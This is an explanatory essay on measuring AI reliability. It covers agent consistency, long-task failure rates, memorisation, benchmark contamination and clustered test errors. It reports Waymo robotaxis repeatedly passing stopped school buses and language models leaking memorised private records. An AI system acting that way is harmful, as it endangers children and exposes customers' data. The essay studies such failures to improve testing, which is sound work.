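Suppose the consistent agent always fails on refunds that involve two currencies. Retrying these requests never helps, but once the operator knows the pattern, it can send them to a person and use the agent for everything else. The operator can't predict which requests a randomly failing agent will get wrong, but a second attempt helps if something detects the first failure, since both attempts fail only 1% of the time.

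Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as part of reliability, partly because users lose trust in a system that approves a request one day and denies it the next. That argument is strongest once someone knows where the consistent failures are. Until then, they may be more dangerous than random ones, because the agent would get a perfect score on an acceptance test that happened to leave out two-currency refunds.

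### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

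Rabanser and colleagues ran every agent five times on each task. They turned off the randomness in a model's word choices where users could control it. Results can still vary, because the order of calculations on a busy server changes slightly from run to run, and a tiny numerical difference early in a long task can lead to a different action later. In separate runs, they reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats.

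Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. A request to "end my plan" can therefore fall in a failure region when "cancel my subscription" does not, although a person would see no difference between them.

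The study's main finding is that 24 months of new models brought only small gains in overall reliability, moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Reliability here is an average of consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It includes whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same amount of computing time in each run, which matter for audits and budgets but do not affect the PFD. An agent could therefore fail far less often than its predecessor but gain little on this scale. The finding also rests on only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and a single software framework for each.

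### Errors that change from run to run

Low outcome consistency means that part of the error is random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, measures how large that part is. It splits a model's error into *bias*, the error of its average answer, and *variance*, the scatter of individual answers around that average:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. For example, in the SWE-bench benchmark, agents repair faults in real software, and short programs called unit tests check each repair. A test scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If one test passes in 70% of runs, the average squared error is 0.3. The bias² is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the error-incoherence is 70%. A test that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0%.

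Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about safety. In all of these settings, errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

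Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy. Error-incoherence can be high even when errors are rare. For example, a unit test that passes in 99% of runs has an error-incoherence of 99%.

Averaging reduces random errors of this kind. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question on a graduate-level science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world can rarely average its attempts this way, because it usually can't undo one before making the next.

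Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that the failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited to tasks with a known right answer, and they accept that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. In their multiple-choice experiments, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so some of the measured variance comes from the different inputs. An operator who uses a fixed prompt might see the same errors recur.

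### Failure on long tasks

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford had described agent failure as a kind of chance process a year earlier. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measures the length of a task by how long a person needs for it. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time, or a constant *hazard rate*, so its success rate halves with every additional half-life h:

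P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

If a task consists of many small steps, each with its own independent chance of ruining the whole, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that did best, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. From that figure, Ord's formula predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR's own estimate for 80% was 15 minutes.

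In February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord replaced his constant failure rate with one that declines during a task. Hamilton had fitted a *Weibull curve*, which adds a parameter called the shape. The failure rate is constant when the shape is 1 and declines when it is lower. According to Ruiqi Zhao, Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The next table compares Ord's original model with a Weibull model of shape 0.7, both with a half-success point of 59 minutes.

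| | Constant hazard | Declining hazard, shape 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length for 80% success | 19 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Task length for 90% success | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Task length for 99% success | 51 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 16% |

The two curves are hard to distinguish near the middle, where METR has plenty of data, but they differ by a factor of six at 99% success. A pass-or-fail target would usually require at least 99% success, so extrapolating to such a strict target from a 50% success rate is very unsafe.

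Ruiqi Zhao objects that the apparent decline in the hazard may come from clustering. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks suit the agent and half do not, and it completes 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, for an average of 50%. If every task has a constant hazard, the success rates for two-hour tasks are 81% and 1%, an average of 41%. Someone who assumed that all tasks were alike would predict 25%, and would conclude from the higher rate that the hazard falls as the agent gets further into a task. The rate is higher because the agent still completes most of the two-hour tasks that suit it, and these account for almost all its successes. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

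Repeated runs can distinguish between the two explanations. In the same example, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task is also 41%, the average of 81% and 1%. If the hazard is constant within every task, two successes at one length are as likely as one success at twice that length. If the hazard fell during a task, two successes would be less likely than the one longer success. Ruiqi Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's older data set, the results pointed to a rising hazard, as would happen if early mistakes made later ones more likely.

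That last result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, including a particular shape for the success curve and a spread of difficulty that stays the same at every task length. In METR's newer data, the result disappeared for tasks that people had been timed on. The result could also mean that a task's difficulty for agents grows faster than the time it takes people.

Ord's curve fits random and systematic failure equally well. If each minute of human work had a 1% chance of containing a step that the agent can never do, success would fall exponentially with task length, as Ord proposed, but running a failed task again would never help. Of the run sets, 83% were unanimous, which suggests that agents' failures are partly of this kind.

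Hägele and colleagues seem to contradict this by finding that errors become less consistent on long tasks. Much of the conflict comes from what each team counts. If a repair has to pass ten unit tests, and each fails independently in 30% of runs, the error-incoherence of the individual tests is 70%, because different tests fail each time. But the repair fails in 97% of runs, because a single failed test is enough. Hägele and colleagues would record highly inconsistent errors, while METR would record a consistent failure. A reliability target normally applies to the whole task, so METR's count is the relevant one for an operator who needs a working repair.

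### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In Austin, Texas, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (January 2026) counted at least 19 incidents since the start of the school year. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the number at two dozen or more. Waymo said none of the incidents involved a collision.

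Waymo responded with new software and in December 2025 filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. It told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that all affected vehicles had the fix by 17 November. CBS News reported at least four more violations after the November update, and a 20 November letter from the school district listed five that month after software updates.

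One later violation had a partly human cause. On 12 January 2026 a robotaxi stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. A software update to the car alone would not have corrected that answer. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that federal investigators saw six vehicles in all pass that bus.

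In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

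The fix was incomplete, since most of the incidents happened after it, but it may still have reduced them. If there had been 40 incidents in the three months before the fix and 60 in the twelve months after, the monthly rate would have fallen from about 13 to 5, even without adjusting for changes in fleet size. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

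Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million of the company's driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The data end in January 2025, before the Austin incidents, but including those incidents would not have changed the figure, because a few dozen violations without a collision do not count as crashes. A low overall crash rate therefore does not refute the school district's complaint.

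Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. If "thousands" means 3,000, then 24 violations in 20 school weeks would be 4 in 10,000 encounters. But the encounters are national and the violations are only those in Austin, so the rate in Austin must be higher. The cause inside Waymo's software is not public, so the violations may not come from a learned component. But they share one recognisable trigger, and a limit on violations per stopped bus would have exposed the problem long before a limit on crashes per mile.

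## Errors that come from memorised training data

A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in a town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. A language model that has stored this riddle can cause three different problems, and people often call all three "memorisation".

If a user changes the departure day to Monday, a model may still give the memorised answer about the horse, although Monday is three days after Friday and the riddle no longer needs a trick answer.

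The model may also reproduce memorised text that it should not, such as a page of a copyrighted riddle book or the home address of a customer whose emails were in the training data.

A test of reasoning may include a published riddle in its original wording. If the model answers from memory, the tester will overestimate how well it would do on unpublished riddles. This is a fault in the test rather than a failure in service.

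### Measuring memorisation

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that depends on what a single training example contributes. Developers train the model many times with the example and many times without it, and compare how often the model gives that example's label:

M = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

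Of 100 networks trained with an image of a No Entry sign half hidden behind a snowplough, 95 might recognise the sign, compared with only 10 of 100 trained without the image. M would then be 0.85, the difference between the two rates, which means the networks have largely memorised the label. For a clear image in daylight, M would be close to 0, because a network can learn the same thing from thousands of similar images. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, calls this quantity self-influence. Retraining a large model hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a mathematical approximation called an influence function to estimate the effect of removing an example, as in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022).

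Testers commonly check language models for memorisation with *prefix extraction*, in which they give the model the opening of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles. The models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly.

The two measures can disagree. If a poem appears on 10,000 websites, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so M is near 0, yet the model may recite the whole poem. A sign detector may have memorised the label of the snowplough image, but it cannot output the image. Prefix extraction also needs text that is hard to guess, because any competent model can continue a predictable sequence such as the alphabet.

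### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Feldman argued that when data has a *long tail*, a model may have to memorise rare examples to reach nearly the best possible accuracy. A long tail consists of many kinds of input that are each very rare but together are common.

Suppose there are 1,000 unusual situations like the snowplough, and each accounts for 1 in 100,000 of the signs that aircraft pass. In a random training set of 100,000 signs, about 368 of these situations will appear exactly once. If training ignores examples that fit no broader pattern, the detector in service could miss every sign in those 368 situations. That would be about 37 in every 10,000 signs, compared with Pai's limit of 2. A detector that memorises each lone example may recognise the next sign in the same situation if it looks similar enough. Memorisation can't help with another 368 or so situations that never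 appear in the training set.

*SoK* explains that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. A network that learns the snowplough image from a single example will therefore also learn a lone mislabelled image, and may then repeat that error on similar signs.

Feldman's argument has limits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical data sets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. Feldman's argument is about labels that help with future inputs, so it gives little reason for a model to retain a customer's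 address. But suppressing all memorisation could make a sign detector worse at the signs it already detects least reliably.

### Arithmetic with new numbers

Early evidence that models give familiar answers to changed questions came from the GSM8K word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. They tested 25 models and reported lower accuracy on the variants, although the drop was negligible for some models, such as GPT-4o. They suspected that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

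Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Such details cut one model's accuracy by more than 65%. The researchers suggest that similar problems in the training data had required subtraction. If so, the models reproduced a familiar method rather than a stored answer.

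The result for new names and numbers has since become much weaker. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that does not treat 50 variants of one problem as independent. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and the harder arithmetic accounted for half of these significant results. With only 100 original problems, the comparison could miss a real drop, but the experiment no longer supports a general claim that language models answer arithmetic problems from memory. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant details.

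Some of these changes affect newer models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that distracting context made only GPT-4o mini collapse, while changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the content of the problems more substantially and still found lower accuracy, with the largest drops where researchers combined several kinds of change.

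### Problems that need a different solution

Changing only the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method needed to solve it, so a model that has learned the method should still succeed. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead changed problems so that they required a different method. In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model must say when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

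The RoR-Bench collection contains 158 such pairs in text and 57 with images, all in Chinese. Average accuracy fell from 73% on the original text problems to 21% on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, fell from 86% to 23%. Of the altered problems that have no solution, it identified only 3% as unsolvable.

Fascendini and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, changing a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick, as with the cowboy who leaves on Monday. They gave each version ten times to each of nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models did much better on the originals, while 100 people who tried the same riddles did much better on the altered versions. In 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the riddle still contained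 a trick.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually detected that the trick was gone. The team ran all the models without extended reasoning, so the results may overstate how often the same models would fail with it. However, extended reasoning may not help much, since models with long reasoning did no better than the others on altered problems in the older RoR-Bench results.

### Pictures with an extra leg

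Altered pictures can show whether a model's answer comes from the image or from memorised data. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a third leg to chickens, then asked five models to count. The models were always right about the unaltered subjects. On altered images, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the usual count or another answer the team had predicted from familiarity.

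*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to test 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 image pairs. The next table shows the results alongside those of the other experiments and the counting results for GPT-5 from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026).

| Experiment | Models, original items | Models, altered items | People, altered items |
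|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, text problems | 73% | 21% | – |
| Vo and colleagues, pictures | 100% | 17% | about 45% to 96% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, pictures | 92% | 50% | 98% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting, GPT-5 only | 93% | 15% | – |
| Fascendini and colleagues, riddles | 85% | 51% | 81% |

The rows use different tasks and models, so they do not show a trend over time. The effect also varies greatly by subject within a single experiment. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual count for 73% of altered insects and other bugs but only 9% of altered houses. GPT-5 did better on altered industrial images (85%) than on the originals (73%).

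Alzahrani and colleagues also found that models overlook missing parts more often than extra ones. Models gave the usual count about 65% of the time when the image showed fewer parts than usual, such as a dog with three legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when it showed more. If the same bias applied to machinery, a system built to check wheels for missing bolts would be worse at detecting those than extra bolts.

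### Is it really recall?

A model may answer an altered question wrongly for reasons other than memorisation. The question may be ambiguous, the model may treat the change as a typing error, or it may be unable to do the task in either version. Researchers have tested several of these explanations.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The altered item is ambiguous | Give it to people | People got 98% of altered pictures right in *CounterCount* |
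| The model "corrects" a supposed typing error | State that the wording is correct and meant literally | Accuracy on altered RoR-Bench problems rose only from 21% to 26% |
| The model is careless because it expects no tricks | Show it five other altered problems with solutions | Accuracy rose by about 10 points in the nine RoR-Bench models reported |
| The model cannot count | Check which wrong answers it gives | In *CounterCount*, 77% of errors gave the usual count |

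The last control is the most informative. Each picture question had four options, so a model that guessed among the three wrong ones would choose the usual count about a third of the time, not 77%. The human figure slightly overstates how well a single person would do, because it is based on the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. Ambiguity may also have caused some of the riddle errors, since people got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong.

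Carelessness explains part of the effect. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had been altered, accuracy rose by 4 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering also added about 4 points, but most of the gap remained.

Another useful control, used in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), compares two kinds of edit to a question. A paraphrase changes the wording but not the answer, while a meaning-changing edit alters the answer with as little new wording as possible. A model that works out the answer should change it only after the meaning-changing edit. A model that recalls a stored answer will tend to keep it after that edit and may lose it after a paraphrase.

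Even these controls do not show that a particular stored text caused the error. Fascendini and colleagues come closest to showing this. They found that the better a model could complete a riddle from its opening, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This correlation does not establish the cause, because the best-known riddles may also have the most tempting answers. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which tests models on altered language puzzles, leaves open whether answers that contradict the puzzle come from a memorised solution or from expectations based on widely spoken languages.

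An operator who only wants to count failures doesn't need to know whether an error comes from one memorised text or from something the model learned across many, because the wrong answer is the same in both cases. The source matters for fixing the error, because deleting one web page might remove a memorised puzzle solution, but the model learned that chickens have two legs from many pages.

### Training text that comes out where it should not

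To test for leaks, researchers usually take passages that they know or suspect were in the training data, give the model the opening of each, and count how often it produces the rest. Such studies generally find that models reproduce a passage more readily if it occurred many times there, and that larger models reproduce more. Most passages almost never appear, while a few appear nearly every time.

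This unevenness makes an average emission rate a poor target. Suppose a company has 100,000 protected customer records. When given the opening of a record, its model completes each of 10 records in 95% of attempts and each of the others in one attempt in a million. The average is 0.96 in 10,000, so the model would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. But anybody who knows the opening of one of those 10 records can almost always obtain the rest of it. A tester who tried 1,000 records at random would have a 90% chance of missing all 10.

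If one of the 10 records belongs to a celebrity, people may request it far more often than all the others combined, and the emission rate in service will then be much higher than the average over records.

A low failure rate per request also gives limited protection, because a user can ask again. If a model emits a passage in 1 of every 1,000 independent requests, a user who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it. A limit per request must therefore account for how many requests a determined user can make.

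Exact repetition is sometimes correct, as when a user asks a model to recite a Shakespeare sonnet. The oracle therefore needs a list of protected passages. It also needs a rule for near copies, since a model that outputs a protected address with one comma changed has still leaked it.

### Tests with answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs that developers long used to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set. The repairs come from public software projects, so both the problems and their solutions are on the web, where developers collect training data.

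OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to question three others, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task and its official fix, and allowed it 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, supplied details of both the task and its fix.

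These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not say what share. The questioning was also far more persistent than an ordinary test, and a model that can recite a fix under such questioning may not use it when solving the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible, which is better evidence that memory affected scores. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

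Other faults in the benchmark pushed scores down. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults, such as checks that reject correct repairs, in 59% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks make up 16% of the whole set, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks would struggle to score much above 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so further gains could come from memorisation as easily as from improved skill.

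Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. No model in OpenAI's audit could recite a complete fix for SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### Correcting a score

If the tester knows how many test items the model has seen, a simple calculation shows how much they matter. Let s be the overall score, c the share of items that the model has seen and always gets right, and a its accuracy on new items. Then

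s = c + (1 − c) · a, so a = (s − c) / (1 − c)

If a model scores 95% on a test, saw 40% of the items in training and answers all of those correctly, its accuracy on the unseen items is 0.55 / 0.6, or about 92%. Its failure rate is therefore about 8.3% on unseen items, compared with 5% on the whole test.

| Share of items seen | Accuracy on new items | Failure rate on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5% |
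| 20% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 75% | 25% |

The same problem affects a test with no failures. If 40% of the sign detector's 14,978 test signs had also been in its training data, only 8,987 would be evidence about new signs. Having no failures on 8,987 signs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3.3 in 10,000, which is too high to meet Pai's target.

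The formula assumes that the model gets every seen item right and that unseen test items are as difficult as the new ones in service. If the model got 98% of seen items right, its accuracy on new items would be 93%. If 40% of real demands were also familiar, the original 95% would be the right figure for that user. Contamination distorts a result when familiar items are more common in the test than in use.

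Usually nobody knows c. A model's failure to recite an item does not prove that the item was absent from its training data. A more direct approach is to write new items and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K by writing GSM1K, a new set of problems similar in style and difficulty. Some model families did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about equally well on both. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) applies a similar design to logic puzzles, pairing three famous stories with four new ones that have the same underlying structure.

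Such comparisons work only if the old and new items are equally hard. One way to check this is to test models whose training ended before anyone published the old items. These models should score about the same on both sets.

### Writing a target for memorised errors

A target for errors in which a model gives a familiar answer to a changed question should use matched pairs of original and altered items. The original item shows that the model can handle the subject, and the altered item shows whether it responds to the change. The score should also record how the model was wrong. The next table gives invented results for 1,000 pairs.

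| Answer to the altered item | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 20 |
| Wrong, repeats the original's answer | 120 | 10 |
| Wrong in another way | 30 | 20 |

The model answers 95% of the original items and 82% of the altered items correctly. The most useful result is that in 130 pairs it gave the old answer to the new question, because these failures look like memorisation. A target might limit such failures to 1% of pairs, and this model would miss it by a wide margin.

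The target also needs a minimum score on the original problems. Otherwise a developer could pass by making the model treat every familiar question as if it had been altered. When Yan and colleagues told models to take each problem literally, Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy rose from 21% to 32% on altered problems but fell from 82% to 44% on the originals.

Setting a separate limit for each type of change prevents a low error rate on easy cases from masking a high one on hard cases. Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends standard doses, and testers alter either the patient's weight or their allergies. The assistant wrongly repeats the standard dose in 0.1% of the weight cases and 6% of the allergy cases. If allergy cases make up a tenth of the test, the average error rate is about 0.7%. The assistant would meet an overall limit of 1%, even though its error rate on allergy cases is six times that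 limit.

For protected text, the limit should apply to each passage. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its model emits each of 1,000 passages in fewer than 1% of requests. Under the zero-failure formula, the model must complete 299 requests per passage, or 299,000 in total, without emitting the passage being tested. If the model emits any passage in 1% or more of requests, it has at most a 5% chance of passing.

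However, a model that emits each passage only once in 100,000 requests, which is a thousand times better than required, would still fail that test 95% of the time, because it would produce about three emissions in 299,000 requests. Allowing each passage one emission in 473 requests gives the same protection against a bad passage, and the good model would pass about 99% of the time, but the test needs 174,000 more requests. If the operator has turned off the randomness in the model's word choices, the tester also has to vary the requests.

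## What clustered errors do to a test result and to backups

The zero-failure test still works for a detector whose misses all lie in one failure region, as long as testers draw each demand independently from real use. Suppose a detector misses every sign that is half covered in snow and no others, and that such signs make up 2 in every 10,000 that an airline's aircraft pass. Each draw then has a 0.0002 chance of producing a missed sign, regardless of earlier draws. The chance of getting through 14,978 draws without a miss is 5%, the same as if the misses were scattered over all kinds of weather. This is because, as in the urn model, the randomness comes from the draw and not from the network.

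To draw signs this way, an airline could record every approach for a year and have a computer pick 14,978 signs at random from the recordings. It is easier to run the detector on ten aircraft until they have passed that many signs, which takes about 250 days. But for a northern airline, 250 days starting in mid-March end in November and include very little snow, so this detector would probably pass. Clustered errors mislead a tester mainly when the tests are also clustered, as they are here in the warmer part of the year.

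### Many tests of the same few cases

Test results become dependent when testers take several from one case. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians calculate this loss using the *design effect*.

Suppose testers collect 100 billing disputes, word each in 20 ways, and give all 2,000 versions to a chatbot. They score each response 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If the failure probability is p, the variance of one score is p(1 − p), written σ² below. Let m be the number of responses per dispute, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same dispute. If ρ is 0, a failure on one wording doesn't make a failure on another more likely. If ρ is 1, all wordings of a dispute succeed or fail together. Assume responses to different disputes are independent.

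The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each dispute has m responses and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has covariance ρσ², so

variance of one dispute's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent responses, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would estimate the failure probability equally well:

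effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 2,000 responses give about as much information as 190 independent ones. The table shows what the tester can claim with 95% confidence if the chatbot never fails in the test.

| Correlation within a dispute | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
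| 0.01 | 1,681 | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 690 | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Adding more wordings of each dispute barely helps. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size of 100 disputes stays below 200 no matter how many wordings each has. A tester who can test 2,000 responses should therefore use 2,000 different disputes, unless disputes are much harder to collect than wordings.

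The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rule of thumb for a test without failures. It works well for failure regions. Suppose the chatbot handles most disputes in any wording but fails on half the wordings of a few, which makes the correlation about 0.5. Testing 20 wordings would almost certainly expose such a dispute. If a test of 100 disputes finds no failures, it shows that fewer than 3% of disputes are of this kind, and since only half their wordings fail, the bound on the failure probability is 1.5%. Suppose instead that in half the disputes all 20 wordings succeed or fail together, while in the rest each wording succeeds or fails independently. The correlation is again 0.5, but the bound is only about 0.3%, because the independent half provides about 1,000 separate tests.

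A test without failures also gives no information about ρ, since all the scores are the same. The tester has to estimate ρ from an earlier version or a similar product that sometimes failed. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each dispute once.

The sign detector has the same problem if its test flights use only a few airports. Suppose the aircraft make 15,000 approaches to 300 different signs, 50 to each, and the correlation between approaches to the same sign is 0.2. The effective sample size is then 1,389. With no misses, the bound is about 22 in 10,000, more than ten times Pai's limit. More approaches to the same signs would hardly lower it, because the effective sample size for 300 signs cannot exceed 1,500 at this correlation. This matters only if the airline will use the detector at other airports. If it won't, the detector will encounter only these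 300 signs, and repeated approaches to them are the right evidence.

### Twelve looks at one sign

The voting rule for runway signs is also sensitive to dependence, because it relies on 12 images of the same sign. When the network misses 10% of images independently, the system misses about 0.5 signs in 10,000. If the network instead never detects 10% of the signs and always detects the rest, it still meets the image requirement, but the system misses 1,000 signs in 10,000, which is 500 times the limit.

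The detector can tolerate very little of this clustering. If nearly all the misses are independent, they cause 0.5 missed signs in 10,000, which leaves room for 1.5 signs that the network misses in every image. In 10,000 approaches, the network processes 120,000 images and misses the sign in 12,000 of them. The 1.5 signs account for 18 of those misses, or about 0.15%.

Milder clustering also causes problems. In every row of the next table, the network misses 10% of all images. In some rows, the miss rate varies from sign to sign, following a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

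| How the missed images are spread | Signs missed per 10,000 (limit: 2) |
|---|---|
| Independently, with the same miss rate for every sign | 0.5 |
| Miss rate varies by sign, standard deviation 3 points | 1.8 |
| Miss rate varies by sign, standard deviation 9.5 points | 81 |
| 0.15% of misses on signs never seen, the rest independent | 2 |
| 1% of misses on signs never seen, the rest independent | 10.5 |
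| All misses on signs never seen | 1,000 |

With a standard deviation of 3 points, most signs have a miss rate between 7% and 13%. This range is narrow for signs in different light and weather, but it uses up nearly all the margin Pai left. A standard deviation of 9.5 points corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1 between images of the same sign, and it puts the detector at 40 times the limit.

Pai argues that the independence assumption is still safe. The system's behaviour ranges from detecting every sign at best to consistently missing them at worst, with random misses in between. Pai concludes that the requirements set the tolerable worst case, and that any systematic behaviour that testers have verified against them will stay within the limit on missed signs.

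Pai's argument is flawed because a real network can do better or worse than one that errs at random. The network that never detects a tenth of the signs does much worse than one that misses images at random, although both miss 10% of images. Pai's conclusion does hold if testers also check the limit on missed signs directly, but then the evidence is the count of missed signs, and the argument about random behaviour adds nothing. Pai partly concedes this by asking for tests on realistic image sequences.

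The choice of test images is important here. To find how many images developers need to measure the miss rate, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

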